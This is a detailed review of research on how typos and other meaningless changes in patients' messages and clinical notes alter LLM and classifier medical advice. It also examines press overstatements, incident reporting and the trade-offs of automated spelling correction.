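Staff can at least question a false alarm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* describes a case at a Nevada hospital in which an AI system reportedly raised a sepsis alert for an older patient with a dialysis catheter. The alert triggered urgent steps that included intravenous fluids. A nurse objected that the fluids could dangerously overload the patient, and a physician ordered a different treatment. The case did not involve misspellings, but it shows that a successful check requires someone who knows the patient to see the alert and be willing to dispute it.

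When a chatbot advises patients directly, no clinician checks the advice. Only the patient could notice an error caused by a misspelling, and the patient probably doesn't know that a misspelling can change the advice.

### Typos in patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether clinically meaningless changes to patients' messages alter the treatment advice that LLMs give. They took the messages from two collections. One, OncQA, pairs questions from cancer patients with short summaries of their records, which GPT-4 had generated. The other contains posts from r/AskaDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. After removing cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically, they had 61 cases from OncQA and 147 from Reddit.

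They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Palmyra-Med, a model specialised in medicine. All four date from 2024 or earlier. Each model received an instruction to act as a primary care physician or an oncologist and to recommend treatment, or to state what else it needed to know. The smaller Llama model then read each answer and extracted a yes or no to three questions:

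- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient come in for a visit?
- Does the patient need a further resource, such as a laboratory test, a scan or a referral?

An LLM can give different advice in response to the same message because it picks its words partly at random. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore ran the unaltered messages several times and used the variation between runs as a baseline. If 10% of answers differed between two runs on clean text and 17% differed after the typos, the reported effect would be 7 percentage points. The table gives these differences for all nine alterations, averaged over the four models and both collections.

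| Alteration | Self-management | Visit | Further resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

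Every figure except the 0.3 for extra spaces was statistically significant. Typos changed the advice on self-management in 7.0% of cases beyond the ordinary variation, on visits in 3.1% and on resources in 0.9%. Colourful language, such as "Oh god" and "really", had the largest effect on all three questions.

Typos changed the self-management advice in 7.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when the message was written entirely in capitals, which leaves every word correctly spelt. The difference is well within the margins of error, which were 3.2 points for typos and 2.4 for capitals. Much of the effect of typos may therefore come from altering the text at all, rather than from misspelling it. Many of these cases were presumably close calls, in which almost any alteration could change the advice.

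The typos were also denser than in most real text. A program inserted or replaced letters at a random 3% of positions, a rate the researchers had tuned to be realistic but noticeable. At that rate, a five-letter word has a 14% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.97^5), which is above the highest published rates for medical records. In one example, a woman with melanoma asks whether a rash is a side effect of her treatment. The program misspelt 4 of the 30 words in her message, producing "feWw", "gshould", "somekthing" and "pastV", which ends in a capital letter few people would type there.

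The damage in this example was limited because "rash", "arms", "legs" and "treatment" were intact. The program also did not change the structured summary of her record, so the model could still read her diagnosis and list of drugs. A test that misspelt only "rash" would have contained fewer errors but might have changed more answers.

### Changes towards more or less care

The direction of a change in advice matters more to a patient than the change itself, because an unnecessary appointment wastes time and money, while wrong advice to stay at home can delay treatment. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore measured two further rates. The reduced care rate counts changes that tell patients to manage at home, no longer advise a visit, or no longer recommend a resource. The reduced care errors rate counts only the reductions that were wrong according to clinicians' own answers. The results for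 typos were as follows, again in percentage points above the variation between repeated runs.

| Effect of typos | Self-management | Visit | Further resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 7.0 (significant) | 3.1 (significant) | 0.9 (significant) |
| Less care | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.9 (significant) | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Less care, wrongly | 1.8 (significant) | 1.1 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) |

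Typos had a significant effect on only two of the six measures of reduced care: they made the models less likely to recommend a visit and more likely to wrongly tell patients to manage at home. On five of the six measures, typos had the smallest effect of the nine alterations. Putting the text in lower case, by comparison, raised the rate of reduced care on the self-management question by 5.2 points.

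If the first two rows are both shares of all cases, most of the extra changes in self-management advice after typos were towards more care. About one of the seven percentage points was a change towards managing at home. The other six would be patients whom the models told to manage at home before the typos and to seek help after them. This is only an estimate, because the smaller figure had a margin of error of 2.6 points.

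The third row seems contradictory because wrong reductions in care are a subset of all reductions, yet the self-management figure is higher for the subset (1.8 compared with 1.0). The two rows probably cover different patients, since the researchers had reliable answers from clinicians for only 80% of the OncQA cases and 60% of the Reddit cases. If those shares apply to the 61 and 147 cases, about 137 patients remain, and 1.8% of them is two or three people in each run. The finding is statistically significant, but it is based on few patients.

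Gourabathina and colleagues report that the alterations did not change the models' overall accuracy, although some alterations wrongly reduced care by more than 5 points. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed this reduction.

An experiment in the paper's appendix was meant to confirm the results without the randomness. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so that each model should always give the same answer to the same text. They report that they assumed a baseline of zero and that the alterations changed 24% of the recommendations on average. But their table lists a baseline of 24.0%, and rates of 24.8%, 24.3% and 24.2% for typos on the three questions. Typos changed nearly a quarter of recommendations if the text is right, but added less than one percentage point if the table is right. The experiment therefore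 doesn't settle how much typos matter when a model's answers are stable.

### Diagnosis in simulated conversations

The same study tested diagnosis separately, on 1,333 case descriptions, most of them from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models had to name the disease from the written case, a conversation with one question, a longer conversation, or a summary of the longer conversation. GPT-4 played the patient and answered using the information in the case. With typos, diagnostic accuracy changed as follows.

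| Format | Change in accuracy with typos (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Written case | −7.0 |
| One question | −7.3 |
| Longer conversation | −6.5 |
| Summary of the conversation | −7.5 |

All four losses in accuracy were significant. Answers moving equally in both directions could explain the changes in care advice, but not these losses.

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse, but their figures don't support this well. The models lost about as much on the written case, with no conversation, as in any of the conversations. The task may explain why the harm was greater than with the patients' messages. Naming one disease out of many is harder than answering yes or no, and a single exam case may depend on one or two unusual words.

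The losses were also similar across alterations. Capital letters lowered accuracy by 6.9 to 8.0 points and swapping the patient's gender lowered it by 7.4 to 7.7, so typos were again no worse than changes that introduced no misspellings. In the conversations, the model making the diagnosis may hardly have seen the typos, because the simulated patient read the altered case and answered in its own words, which GPT-4 would normally spell correctly. Typos could still have lowered accuracy by leading the simulated patient to misunderstand or omit a symptom, but the paper does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

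### How clinicians respond to the same changes

A model that changes its advice may be no less consistent than a doctor. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The MedPerturb Dataset* by giving 800 patient descriptions to four LLMs and to 36 medical students, whom the paper calls "clinicians", and asking both groups the same three questions about care. The dataset covers changes in gender, style (uncertain or colourful language) and format (a conversation between two AI agents, or an AI-written summary of one), but it does not include typos.

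The models were much more cautious than the students, who recommended self-management about 37% more often. The researchers concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students. They measured this with mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original text helps predict the answer to the altered one.

Mutual information is a flawed measure of consistency here because it is always low when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that recommended self-management for 2 patients in 100 and never changed its answers would score only 0.10 (using natural logarithms). A student who recommended self-management for half of the patients and changed one answer in five in each direction would score 0.19, and so would appear more consistent than the model. The real models gave the same answer for nearly all patients on the self-management and resources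 questions, so the measure probably exaggerated their inconsistency on those questions.

Format had the opposite effect. The students recommended self-management over 30% more often when they read AI-written summaries instead of the original descriptions, while the models' recommendations hardly changed on average. The summaries may have left out or understated symptoms. A doctor who reads only an AI summary of a patient's message might not see the original misspelling, or the symptom that the software failed to recognise, and so might not catch the error.

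Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience and tested five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google. They measured accuracy instead of mutual information, and the correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original text.

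On the original text, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 15.9. MedGemma was less accurate on the original text but never lost more than 3.6 points. In cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the change, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while Qwen2.5's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell by 16.3 points. A change in the patient's real condition is therefore unlikely to explain the models' losses.

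These models recommended unnecessary visits and tests more often than the physicians did, and in many cases the alterations made this worse. The 2025 study, by contrast, had emphasised reductions in care. Whether an LLM recommends too much care or too little seems to depend on the model and the instruction, so a hospital can't assume that a misspelling will always make an LLM recommend less treatment, or always more.

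*Sense and Sensitivity* tested only gender and tone, so it did not repeat the typo experiment on newer models. No other published study appears to have done so with the same questions about care. The closest recent evidence is Delaunay's typo test, which included triage but did not report triage results separately.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) offers indirect evidence from emergency triage. It showed Claude each case piece by piece, sometimes without the chief complaint, which is the patient's main reason for coming. Leaving the complaint out resembles misspelling it beyond recognition. Without it, Claude's score was about 0.07 lower when it had seen only the first few pieces of information. Once it had seen the whole case, its score was about 0.02 lower, which could be due to chance. A misspelt complaint would therefore probably matter most at the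 start, when a patient has typed only a few words and the software is already deciding how urgent the case is.

### Press accounts of "a single typo"

News coverage of the 2025 study overstated the effect of typos. According to Futurism, "a single typo" is enough to raise the chance that an AI will dismiss a patient's illness. A summary from the MIT Jameel Clinic likewise warned of "one little typo". The researchers misspelt roughly one word in seven and did not test the effect of a single typo. Colourful language changed the advice on self-management nearly twice as often as typos did.

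Several accounts also got the direction wrong. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* said that all nine alterations increased suggestions of self-management by 7 to 9%, and Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* repeated the figure. But the paper's 7 to 9% covers changes in either direction, including from "manage at home" to "get help". For typos, the increase in advice to manage at home was 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

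MIT News also reported that "these same changes" do not affect the accuracy of human clinicians, citing the team's follow-up work. *The MedPerturb Dataset* and *Sense and Sensitivity* partly support this for gender and tone, but neither included typos. Clinicians probably cope well with misspellings, since Moradi and colleagues found that people with medical training could nearly always understand altered sentences. However, nobody in these studies gave physicians the misspelt messages and asked the same three questions about care.

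The messages about care came from Reddit and from a collection with AI-generated patient summaries, so the results provide little evidence about notes written by hospital staff. HealthDay, however, described the researchers as altering records.

### Thirty changed outputs in 10,000 notes

An invented example shows how these rates might combine in a hospital. Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 notes, and in each one the label depends mainly on one decisive word. Writers misspell that word in 5% of the notes, and the misspelling flips the label in 6% of those. The number of changed outputs is

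10,000 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 30.

Both rates are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them.

| Decisive word misspelt | 2% of those flip | 6% flip | 40% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| in 1% of notes | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| in 5% of notes | 10 | 30 | 200 |
| in 10% of notes | 20 | 60 | 400 |

The top row corresponds to the 1% error rate in the Brazilian patient histories, if clinicians misspell decisive words no more often than other words. The right-hand column might suit short messages classified by a word-count model, where misspelling "headache" can remove the only useful word. The columns nearer the left suit long notes that mention the same condition several times.

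Of 30 changed outputs, perhaps 18 go from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, which lowers accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. The 12 corrections don't help the 18 patients with new errors, though. If the labels are "urgent" and "routine", some of the 18 errors will be false alarms, which take up staff time, and the others will be urgent cases that now wait in the routine queue. Staff will catch some of those as they read the notes. The number of patients harmed could be zero, or a few among the thousands the hospital sees.

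The calculation also treats misspellings in different notes as independent, which they are not. One doctor who always writes "tracheostomy" without its first "r" could account for many of the thirty, and those affected would all be that doctor's patients.

### Who may bear more of the errors

Misspellings could affect some groups more than others, but researchers have mostly assumed this rather than measured it. Gourabathina and colleagues say the typos and extra spaces they added simulate the writing of people with limited English or less skill with technology. They cite research showing that such patients face barriers to care, but they collected no messages from them. Joshi and colleagues similarly assume that patients make typing errors when ill, stressed or in a hurry, and that people with limited English confuse words that sound alike. They cite an estimate that about 14% of health-related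 searches contain a typo, but the estimate does not show who makes these typos.

The assumption is reasonable. If people in one group misspell the decisive word in 15% of their messages instead of 5%, and everything else is equal, the example above gives 90 changed outputs per 10,000 messages instead of 30. But someone writing in a second language may also write less, which leaves fewer other clues, and may spell an unfamiliar word by ear, as the cancer patients who wrote "byopsi" and "methastasis" apparently did. Random insertions like "gshould" don't resemble these phonetic misspellings, so the existing tests don't show whether a model would handle them better or worse.

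If people type worse as they get sicker, misspellings will be most common in the messages where a missed emergency would do the most harm. Misspellings can also result from symptoms such as confusion, tremor or poor vision. A nurse might take a garbled message as a warning sign, but software that corrects or ignores the errors would lose that information. No study described here recorded how sick patients were when they typed.

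Researchers did measure differences by gender. After the program inserted extra spaces (not typos), the models in the 2025 study made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. After most of the alterations, they also recommended staying away from the clinic more often for women than for men. The gap persisted in some cases when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model predicted, even though no model's predictions were more than 60% accurate. These results show that the same alteration can affect two groups differently, but not that women misspell more.

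The study used colourful and uncertain language to represent people with a dramatic manner or anxiety about their health, and typos and added spaces to represent people with limited English. Typos reduced care less than any other alteration. Medical Economics nevertheless suggested that the effect of colourful and uncertain language puts people who are not fluent in English at greater risk.

### Evidence from deployed systems

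A web search of incident databases found no documented case in which a misspelling caused a deployed clinical classifier or diagnosis-support system to harm a patient. The search was far from exhaustive, and the databases are poorly suited to finding such cases.

Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, explored events involving AI that Pennsylvania hospitals had reported to a state database. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), the state agency that runs the database, found very few reports that name AI as a cause or contributing factor. It warns that the true number could be higher, because staff may not know that a device uses AI, or may not mention it. If staff often fail to recognise AI's role in an event, they are even less likely to trace an error to a misspelt word in the AI's input.

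In August 2026, ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, expanded its reporting network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). It is too early to know whether any of the reports will involve misspellings.

The public cases of bad medical advice from AI appear to have causes other than misspellings. OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026) lists a study in which ChatGPT Health, a tool that gives the public medical guidance, failed to recommend emergency care in over half of serious cases. The entry doesn't attribute these failures to misspellings, and the test's format may have affected the rate. If the rate is even roughly right for real use, the tool's other errors would far outnumber any that typos add. In July 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT's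 medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported on a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect people who seek health advice, neither of which concerns spelling.

Staff told one patient that a wrong diagnosis in their record was "a typo". This is the closest thing to a real case in the evidence on medical records, but an AI scribe had introduced the error, and no classifier had misread anything.

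To show that a misspelling caused harm, an investigator would need the patient's original text, the exact version of the model that processed it, and a record of what staff saw and did. The investigator could then correct the spelling and run the text again, several times if the model's output varies. If the model consistently produced the correct label for the corrected text but rarely for the original, the misspelling probably caused the wrong label. The investigator would still need to show that the patient would have received different care with the correct label.

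## Correcting spelling before classification

A hospital can run its notes through a spelling corrector before passing them to a classifier. If the corrector changes "dyspmea" back to "dyspnea", even a word-count model gets the right word. But correctors also sometimes replace a correct word, or replace a misspelling with the wrong word. The best ones now choose the right word for over 95% of known misspellings in hospital notes, but in most experiments correction improved the later task only slightly, either because it left or introduced too many errors or because the misspellings had little effect on the classifier to begin with.

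### How a corrector chooses a word

A typical corrector detects a suspect word, lists possible replacements, scores them, and then either edits the word or leaves it alone. A dictionary check is enough to find non-word errors, but to find real-word errors, the program has to test every word to see whether another would fit much better.

The candidates are dictionary words within a small edit distance of the suspect word, usually one or two. Edit distance is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one string into another, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a letter or swaps two adjacent letters. Searching by edit distance misses some words spelled by ear, so some correctors also compare sounds. *Unsupervised Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of English and Dutch Clinical Free-Text*, by Fivez, Šuster and Daelemans, presents one that reduces each word to a rough outline of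 its consonants, so that "antibiotic" becomes "ANTPTK", and adds words with nearly the same outline to the candidates.

Many correctors score the candidates with the noisy-channel rule, which treats a misspelling as a correct word that was distorted on its way to the page. Given the observed string s, the corrector chooses the word w that maximises

P(w) × P(s given w).

A spelling correction program can score each candidate word w for a typed string s by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the probability that the writer would use w, which the program usually estimates from how often w occurs in similar notes. The second is the probability that someone who meant w would type s. By Bayes' rule, the product is proportional to the probability that w is the intended word, given that the writer typed s.

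For example, "enemia" is one edit away from "anemia" and one edit away from "enema". The probabilities below are invented.

| | anemia | enema |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word | 0.0004 | 0.00005 |
| Probability of typing "enemia" for it | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Product | 0.00000004 | 0.00000001 |

"Anemia" scores four times as high as "enema", so the corrector picks it every time. This choice is correct in "iron deficiency due to enemia" but wrong in "fluid injected with enemia". To tell the two apart, the corrector has to use each word's probability in context instead of its overall probability. If "enema" has a probability of 0.01 after "fluid injected with" and "anemia" only 0.00001, "enema" scores 2,000 times as high.

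Word frequencies also depend on the kind of text. Fivez and colleagues found the phrase "now goint to be intubated" in a MIMIC-III note. In everyday English, "going" would be the obvious correction, but "joint" and "point" are more common in these intensive-care records, so a corrector that relied on frequency chose "point". Their context-sensitive version chose "going". It represented each word as a list of numbers, as Workman and colleagues did to find misspellings, and compared each candidate with up to nine words on either side of the misspelling.

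Kim, Weiss and Ravikumar (2022), in *Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of Clinical Text via Conditional Independence*, added context to the noisy-channel rule. They assumed that a typo depends only on the intended word and not on the words around it, so they could model context and typing errors separately. A language model trained on MIMIC-III notes estimates how well each candidate word fits the context, and this estimate is multiplied by e^(−5d), where d is the edit distance. Before an adjustment for word length, a word two edits away must be about 148 times as likely in the context as a word one edit away to score higher.

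### Accuracy on known misspellings

Lai and colleagues (2015) built a noisy-channel spelling corrector for clinical notes. It did not use context, and it corrected nearly 80% of the misspellings in their own test, which contained only 78. Fivez and colleagues then ran it on their 873 examples from MIMIC-III, where it corrected 62%. The table gives results on those examples and on 574 misspellings from health questions that the public had sent to an online service.

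| Corrector | Hospital notes (MIMIC-III) | Public's health questions |
|---|---|---|
| HunSpell, a general spell checker | 52.7% | – |
| Lai and colleagues' program | 62.0% | – |
| Fivez and colleagues, frequency only | 87.9% | – |
| Fivez and colleagues, with context | 88.2% | – |
| CSpell, built for health questions | – | 54.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, best version | 96.6% | 69.5% |

The last figure for hospital notes is not directly comparable with the others. A doctor who reviewed the 873 examples for Kim and colleagues found that 30 of the supposedly correct answers were wrong. The context-sensitive program by Fivez and colleagues scored 92.1% against the revised answers, so the real improvement was about 4.5 percentage points instead of 8.

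Context contributed little to the earlier gains. The frequency-only corrector in the third row uses the same scoring method as Lai and colleagues' program, but with a larger dictionary and word counts from 425 million words of MIMIC-III notes. These changes raised accuracy by 26 points, while adding context produced only three more correct answers out of 873. On Dutch notes, the context-sensitive version did worse than the frequency-only one (76.5% compared with 79.7%). A hospital that wants to improve a corrector might therefore start with a good medical dictionary and word counts from its own notes.

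Context also works poorly without the spelling. When Kim and colleagues removed the typing factor and used only the language model to find the best-fitting word, accuracy on the hospital notes fell to about 37%. Many words can fit a gap in a clinical sentence, including words that would change the diagnosis.

The much lower score on the public's questions matters for software that reads patients' messages. Unlike the MIMIC-III examples, these questions use informal language and contain real-word errors. In this kind of text, where people are most likely to be guessing at the spelling, the corrector got 78% of symptoms right but only 68% of substances, a group that includes drugs.

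Correcting misspellings would be even harder in ordinary use, because the researchers told their programs which word was misspelt. Kim and colleagues also corrected any other misspellings in the same question first. The tests therefore measured how well a program corrects a known error, but not whether it can find the error or how many correct words it would wrongly change.

### The cost of false alarms

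An early experiment shows how much damage false alarms can do. *A UMLS-based spell checker for natural language processing in vaccine safety* (Tolentino, Matters and colleagues, 2007) describes a spelling corrector for reports of health problems after vaccination. Its dictionary held nearly half a million general English and medical entries. The researchers tested the corrector on 8,131 words from Canadian reports, in which human readers had found 43 misspellings.

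The program detected 32 of the 43 misspellings, but it made 68 corrections, so the other 36 changed words that the readers had considered correct. Even if it had repaired all 32 properly, the text would have ended up with 47 errors (11 missed and 36 new), up from 43. One word it wrongly flagged was "loonie", the Canadian dollar coin, which doctors had used to describe the size of a rash or swelling.

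Tolentino and colleagues report a specificity of 100%, meaning that the program left all the correct words alone. That figure is rounded. The program changed 36 of about 8,090 correct words, or 0.4%, which was enough to do more harm than good because there were so few misspellings to repair. In general, correction reduces the number of errors only if

r × f > (1 − r) × h,

where r is the share of words that are misspelt, f the share of misspellings that the program fixes, and h the share of correct words that it spoils. If the program fixes 90% of misspellings and 10% of words are misspelt, it can spoil up to 10% of the correct words before the text gets worse. At the 1% error rate of the Brazilian patient histories, it can spoil only 0.9%. Correcting clean notes therefore takes a much more cautious program than correcting messy ones.

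### Correction by large language models

An LLM can correct a whole passage at once, without a separate dictionary or list of candidates. Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing*, tested seven LLMs that a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. They inserted errors into about one word in ten in 31 Japanese pathology reports of 100 to 400 characters. The errors included deleted, added and swapped characters, as well as conversion errors, in which a typist enters the sound of a word and the software converts it to the wrong characters, often producing a different real word.

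One pathologist compared the models' output with the original reports. The table shows the share of each model's edits that were correct (precision), the share of typos it fixed (recall), and the number of times it dropped or distorted a whole phrase or sentence.

| Model | Edits that were right | Typos fixed | Large deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 83% | 58% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 54% | 1 |
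| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 74% | 69% | 0 |
| SIP-jmed (medical, Japanese) | 71% | 71% | 4 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 67% | 74% | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65% | 61% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 49% | 1 |

Qwen3-Next Instruct had the best overall balance between fixing typos and avoiding harmful edits. For every 100 typos, it fixed about 69 and made about 24 harmful edits, some of which replaced a typo with another wrong word. MedGemma made fewer harmful edits but left more typos in place. SIP-jmed repaired some difficult pathology terms that the other models missed, but it also damaged a phrase or sentence four times in only 31 reports. Such damage could delete the tumour type that a classifier is meant to identify, whereas the original typo might not have affected the result.

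In real reports, a larger share of a model's edits would probably be harmful, because there are fewer typos to fix and the model can still alter correct text. Kawai and colleagues did not test commercial models, which might well do better. They also sampled few reports, so small differences between the models in the table mean little.

An LLM can also flag misspellings that do not exist. Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, to find and correct errors in notes from Australian aged-care homes. They checked its detection against 136 notes they had corrected by hand. Mixtral flagged valid terms such as "perianal" and "obs" (observations) as errors, and listed the misspelling "angly" for a note that said "angry".

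Its list of errors was exactly right for 45% of the notes and off by one word for another 17%. Elsewhere, the article reports correct detection in 63% of notes, which probably combines the two groups.

Correction with Mixtral reduced the error rate by a little over half, from 7.5% to 3.4%. However, this rate only includes misspelt words and missing spaces, so replacing a misspelling with a correctly spelt but wrong word counts as a success.

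### Information extraction after correction

The strongest evidence both for and against correction comes from *MLM-based typographical error correction of unstructured medical texts for named entity recognition*, by Lee, Heo and colleagues (2022). They inserted typos into two kinds of text, corrected them, and measured how well a BERT model then extracted certain terms. Extracting terms is a different task from classification, but many classifiers rely on terms that another program has extracted.

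The first set of texts was research abstracts, in which the model had to mark disease names. Its F1 score fell from 0.89 on clean text to 0.85 with typos in 5% of words, 0.82 with 10% and 0.77 with 15%. In a separate test with 16% typos, correction raised the score from 0.77 to 0.79, recovering only about a sixth of the loss.

The corrector's accuracy explains much of this. It fixed 81% of the typos, but about a third of its edits were wrong. These figures imply that the 24,497-word test contained roughly 1,700 to 2,500 errors after correction, down from 3,944, which is an error rate of 7% to 10%. Text with uncorrected typos at that rate had scored 0.82 or higher, but the corrected text scored only 0.79. The errors in the corrected text may therefore have done more harm than the same number of typos, perhaps because many were real words with a different meaning.

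Correction helped far more on the second set of texts, surgical pathology records of lung cancer patients at a hospital in Seoul. The model had to extract details such as the organ, location, operation and tumour size. With typos in 7% of words, correction raised the F1 score from 0.60 to 0.85. The model found only 31% of the words that begin an organ's name before correction, and 82% afterwards. Extraction of tumour sizes was unaffected, presumably because they consist mostly of numbers.

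Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the terms. In the pathology records, half of the terms were single words such as "lung", so a typo could leave little to identify the term. About a fifth of the disease names in the abstracts had four or more words, so the model could often recognise them from the words that were spelled correctly. Pathology records also have a small and repetitive vocabulary, which may make it easier to guess the intended word. However, the corrector was no better overall on these records, where it fixed 76% of typos and 30% of its edits were wrong. Correction of the same quality can therefore greatly improve results on one task while barely changing them on another.

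### Predicting death, falls and depression

Sarwar and colleagues tested how spelling correction affects classifiers, using two sets of records. They assumed MIMIC-III was free of errors, so they added errors to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the words in the notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care, then trained classifiers to predict which of 35,774 patients would die. They also trained classifiers to predict depression and falls from the aged-care notes, once on the original text and once on Mixtral's corrected version.

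The classifiers received the text either as TF-IDF word counts or as embeddings from models such as BERT, averaged over all of a patient's notes. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve, which for the first task is the probability that a patient who died gets a higher risk score than one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers published the mortality scores mainly as graphs, and the aged-care provider did not allow them to publish exact scores for its residents.

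| Task | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Death (errors added) | logistic regression | best with most kinds of input |
| Death | XGBoost (combined decision trees) on embeddings | score already fell below the 10% error rate |
| Death | small neural network | no consistent trend as errors increased |
| Death | classifiers overall | little change below 10% errors, larger losses from 10% |
| Depression and falls (errors corrected) | all | correction changed the score by only 0.002 to 0.004 |
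| Depression and falls | logistic regression | worst of the classifiers |
| Depression and falls | XGBoost | better than logistic regression |

TF-IDF did better than embeddings on all the tasks. The researchers conclude that classifiers tolerate error rates below about 10% and that hospitals should correct notes with higher rates. But when they added errors to the MIMIC-III notes, the only rate they tested below 10% was 5%, so the experiment can't show where between 5% and 10% the losses begin. The size of the losses is also unclear. The researchers write in the summary that performance declined significantly from 10%, but in the results section they call the reduction "not substantial".

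Some of the added errors could hardly have affected the classifiers. Besides misspelling words, the researchers removed spaces, often next to punctuation, producing strings like "crafts,and". The software that prepared the word counts splits text at punctuation, so it would still have counted two correct words. At a nominal error rate of 10%, the share of words that the classifiers could not recognize was therefore less than 10%.

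The classifiers had also trained on notes with the same error rate as the test notes, so they could learn common misspellings. Figures in the study's preprint, *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation* (2025), suggest that they did. Adding 5% errors raised the number of different words that occurred more than five times from 32,804 to 84,962, so many of the new strings were common enough to get their own vocabulary entries. Misspellings might reduce performance more in a classifier trained on clean notes.

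MIMIC-III contains misspellings, although Sarwar and colleagues assume it has none. They justify the assumption by saying that no study had reported any, but Fivez and colleagues had published their 873 examples in 2017, including "sympots" for "symptoms" and "phebilitis" for "phlebitis". Fivez and colleagues searched only strings that occurred five times or fewer, but about 96,000 of the 129,000 different words in the notes that Sarwar and colleagues used were that rare. Many of these will be names, abbreviations and unusual terms, but a large number could be misspellings.

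The comparison between 5% and 20% added errors is still valid, but the true error rates were all higher than the stated ones by an unknown amount, because the "clean" notes already contained errors. The difference hardly matters if MIMIC-III's own error rate is near the bottom of the published range for medical records. If that rate is 5%, the notes started with as many errors as the researchers added in their first step, and the classifiers could tolerate about 10% errors instead of 5%.

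The aged-care result doesn't depend on this assumption and is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to correct its notes. The errors were real, and correcting them reduced the number of different words in one of the preprint's datasets from 59,535 to 38,307. The predictions hardly changed, probably because each resident's notes for a 30-day period came to about 2,600 words and repeated the same facts many times.

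Older work also found small effects. In *Assessing the effect of preprocessing of clinical notes on classification tasks*, Moni (2024) prepared notes in several ways before using them to detect 16 health conditions. The steps included correcting spelling, expanding abbreviations and removing punctuation. About 5% of the words counted as misspelt. Changing the number or order of the steps made no significant difference, but Moni did not isolate the effect of spelling correction, so it may have helped slightly while another step did harm. A Russian study of patients' allergy histories, which Moni reviews, found that correcting errors and then reducing each word to its dictionary form improved results.

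### A corrector that leaves doubtful words alone

If harmful edits are worse than missed errors, a corrector should edit only when it has strong evidence. Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, built what they call a "reliability layer" on this principle. It considers dictionary words within two edits of the original word and scores each by how common it is, how well it fits the word on either side, and how many edits it requires. It replaces the original word only if the best candidate's score is higher by a set margin.

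Further rules protect the words that correctors most often damage:

- The program never changes words of three letters or fewer.
- It normally leaves abbreviations in capitals and strings that mix letters and numbers alone, such as "IL-6", the name of a protein.
- It demands a larger margin before replacing a word that is already in its vocabulary.

For each word it considers changing, the program also records the original word and its position, the candidates and their scores, the margin, any rule that blocked the change, and the final decision. The same input always produces the same output, which is often not true of an LLM. If a classifier mislabels a note, staff can therefore check whether the corrector caused the error and, if so, find which setting to change.

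On 2,104 words chosen for the purpose, the program fixed 94.6% of the artificial errors and made no harmful edits to the correct words. Hassan and colleagues then tested its effect on a word-count classifier that sorted 10,000 abstracts of COVID-19 research into prevention, treatment and epidemiology. They ran the classifier four times:

| Run | Text | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | original abstracts | 0.7732 |
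| Noisy | abstracts with artificial errors | 0.7654 |
| Restored | noisy abstracts after correction | 0.7717 |
| Safety | clean abstracts after correction | 0.7721 |

Performance fell from 0.7732 to 0.7654, and spelling correction raised it to 0.7717, recovering about 80% of the loss. But the loss was only 0.008, so there was little to recover. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from 0.0001 to 0.0122, so the true benefit could be almost nothing or more than the whole measured loss.

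The safety run makes this design more informative than a simple before-and-after comparison because it measures the effect of correcting clean abstracts, which lowered the score by 0.0011. The program must therefore have changed some words in them, even though it made no harmful edits on the 2,104 test words. If these small differences are real, correction would raise the average score only when more than about 15% of the texts were noisy, because the gain on noisy text was nearly six times the loss on clean text.

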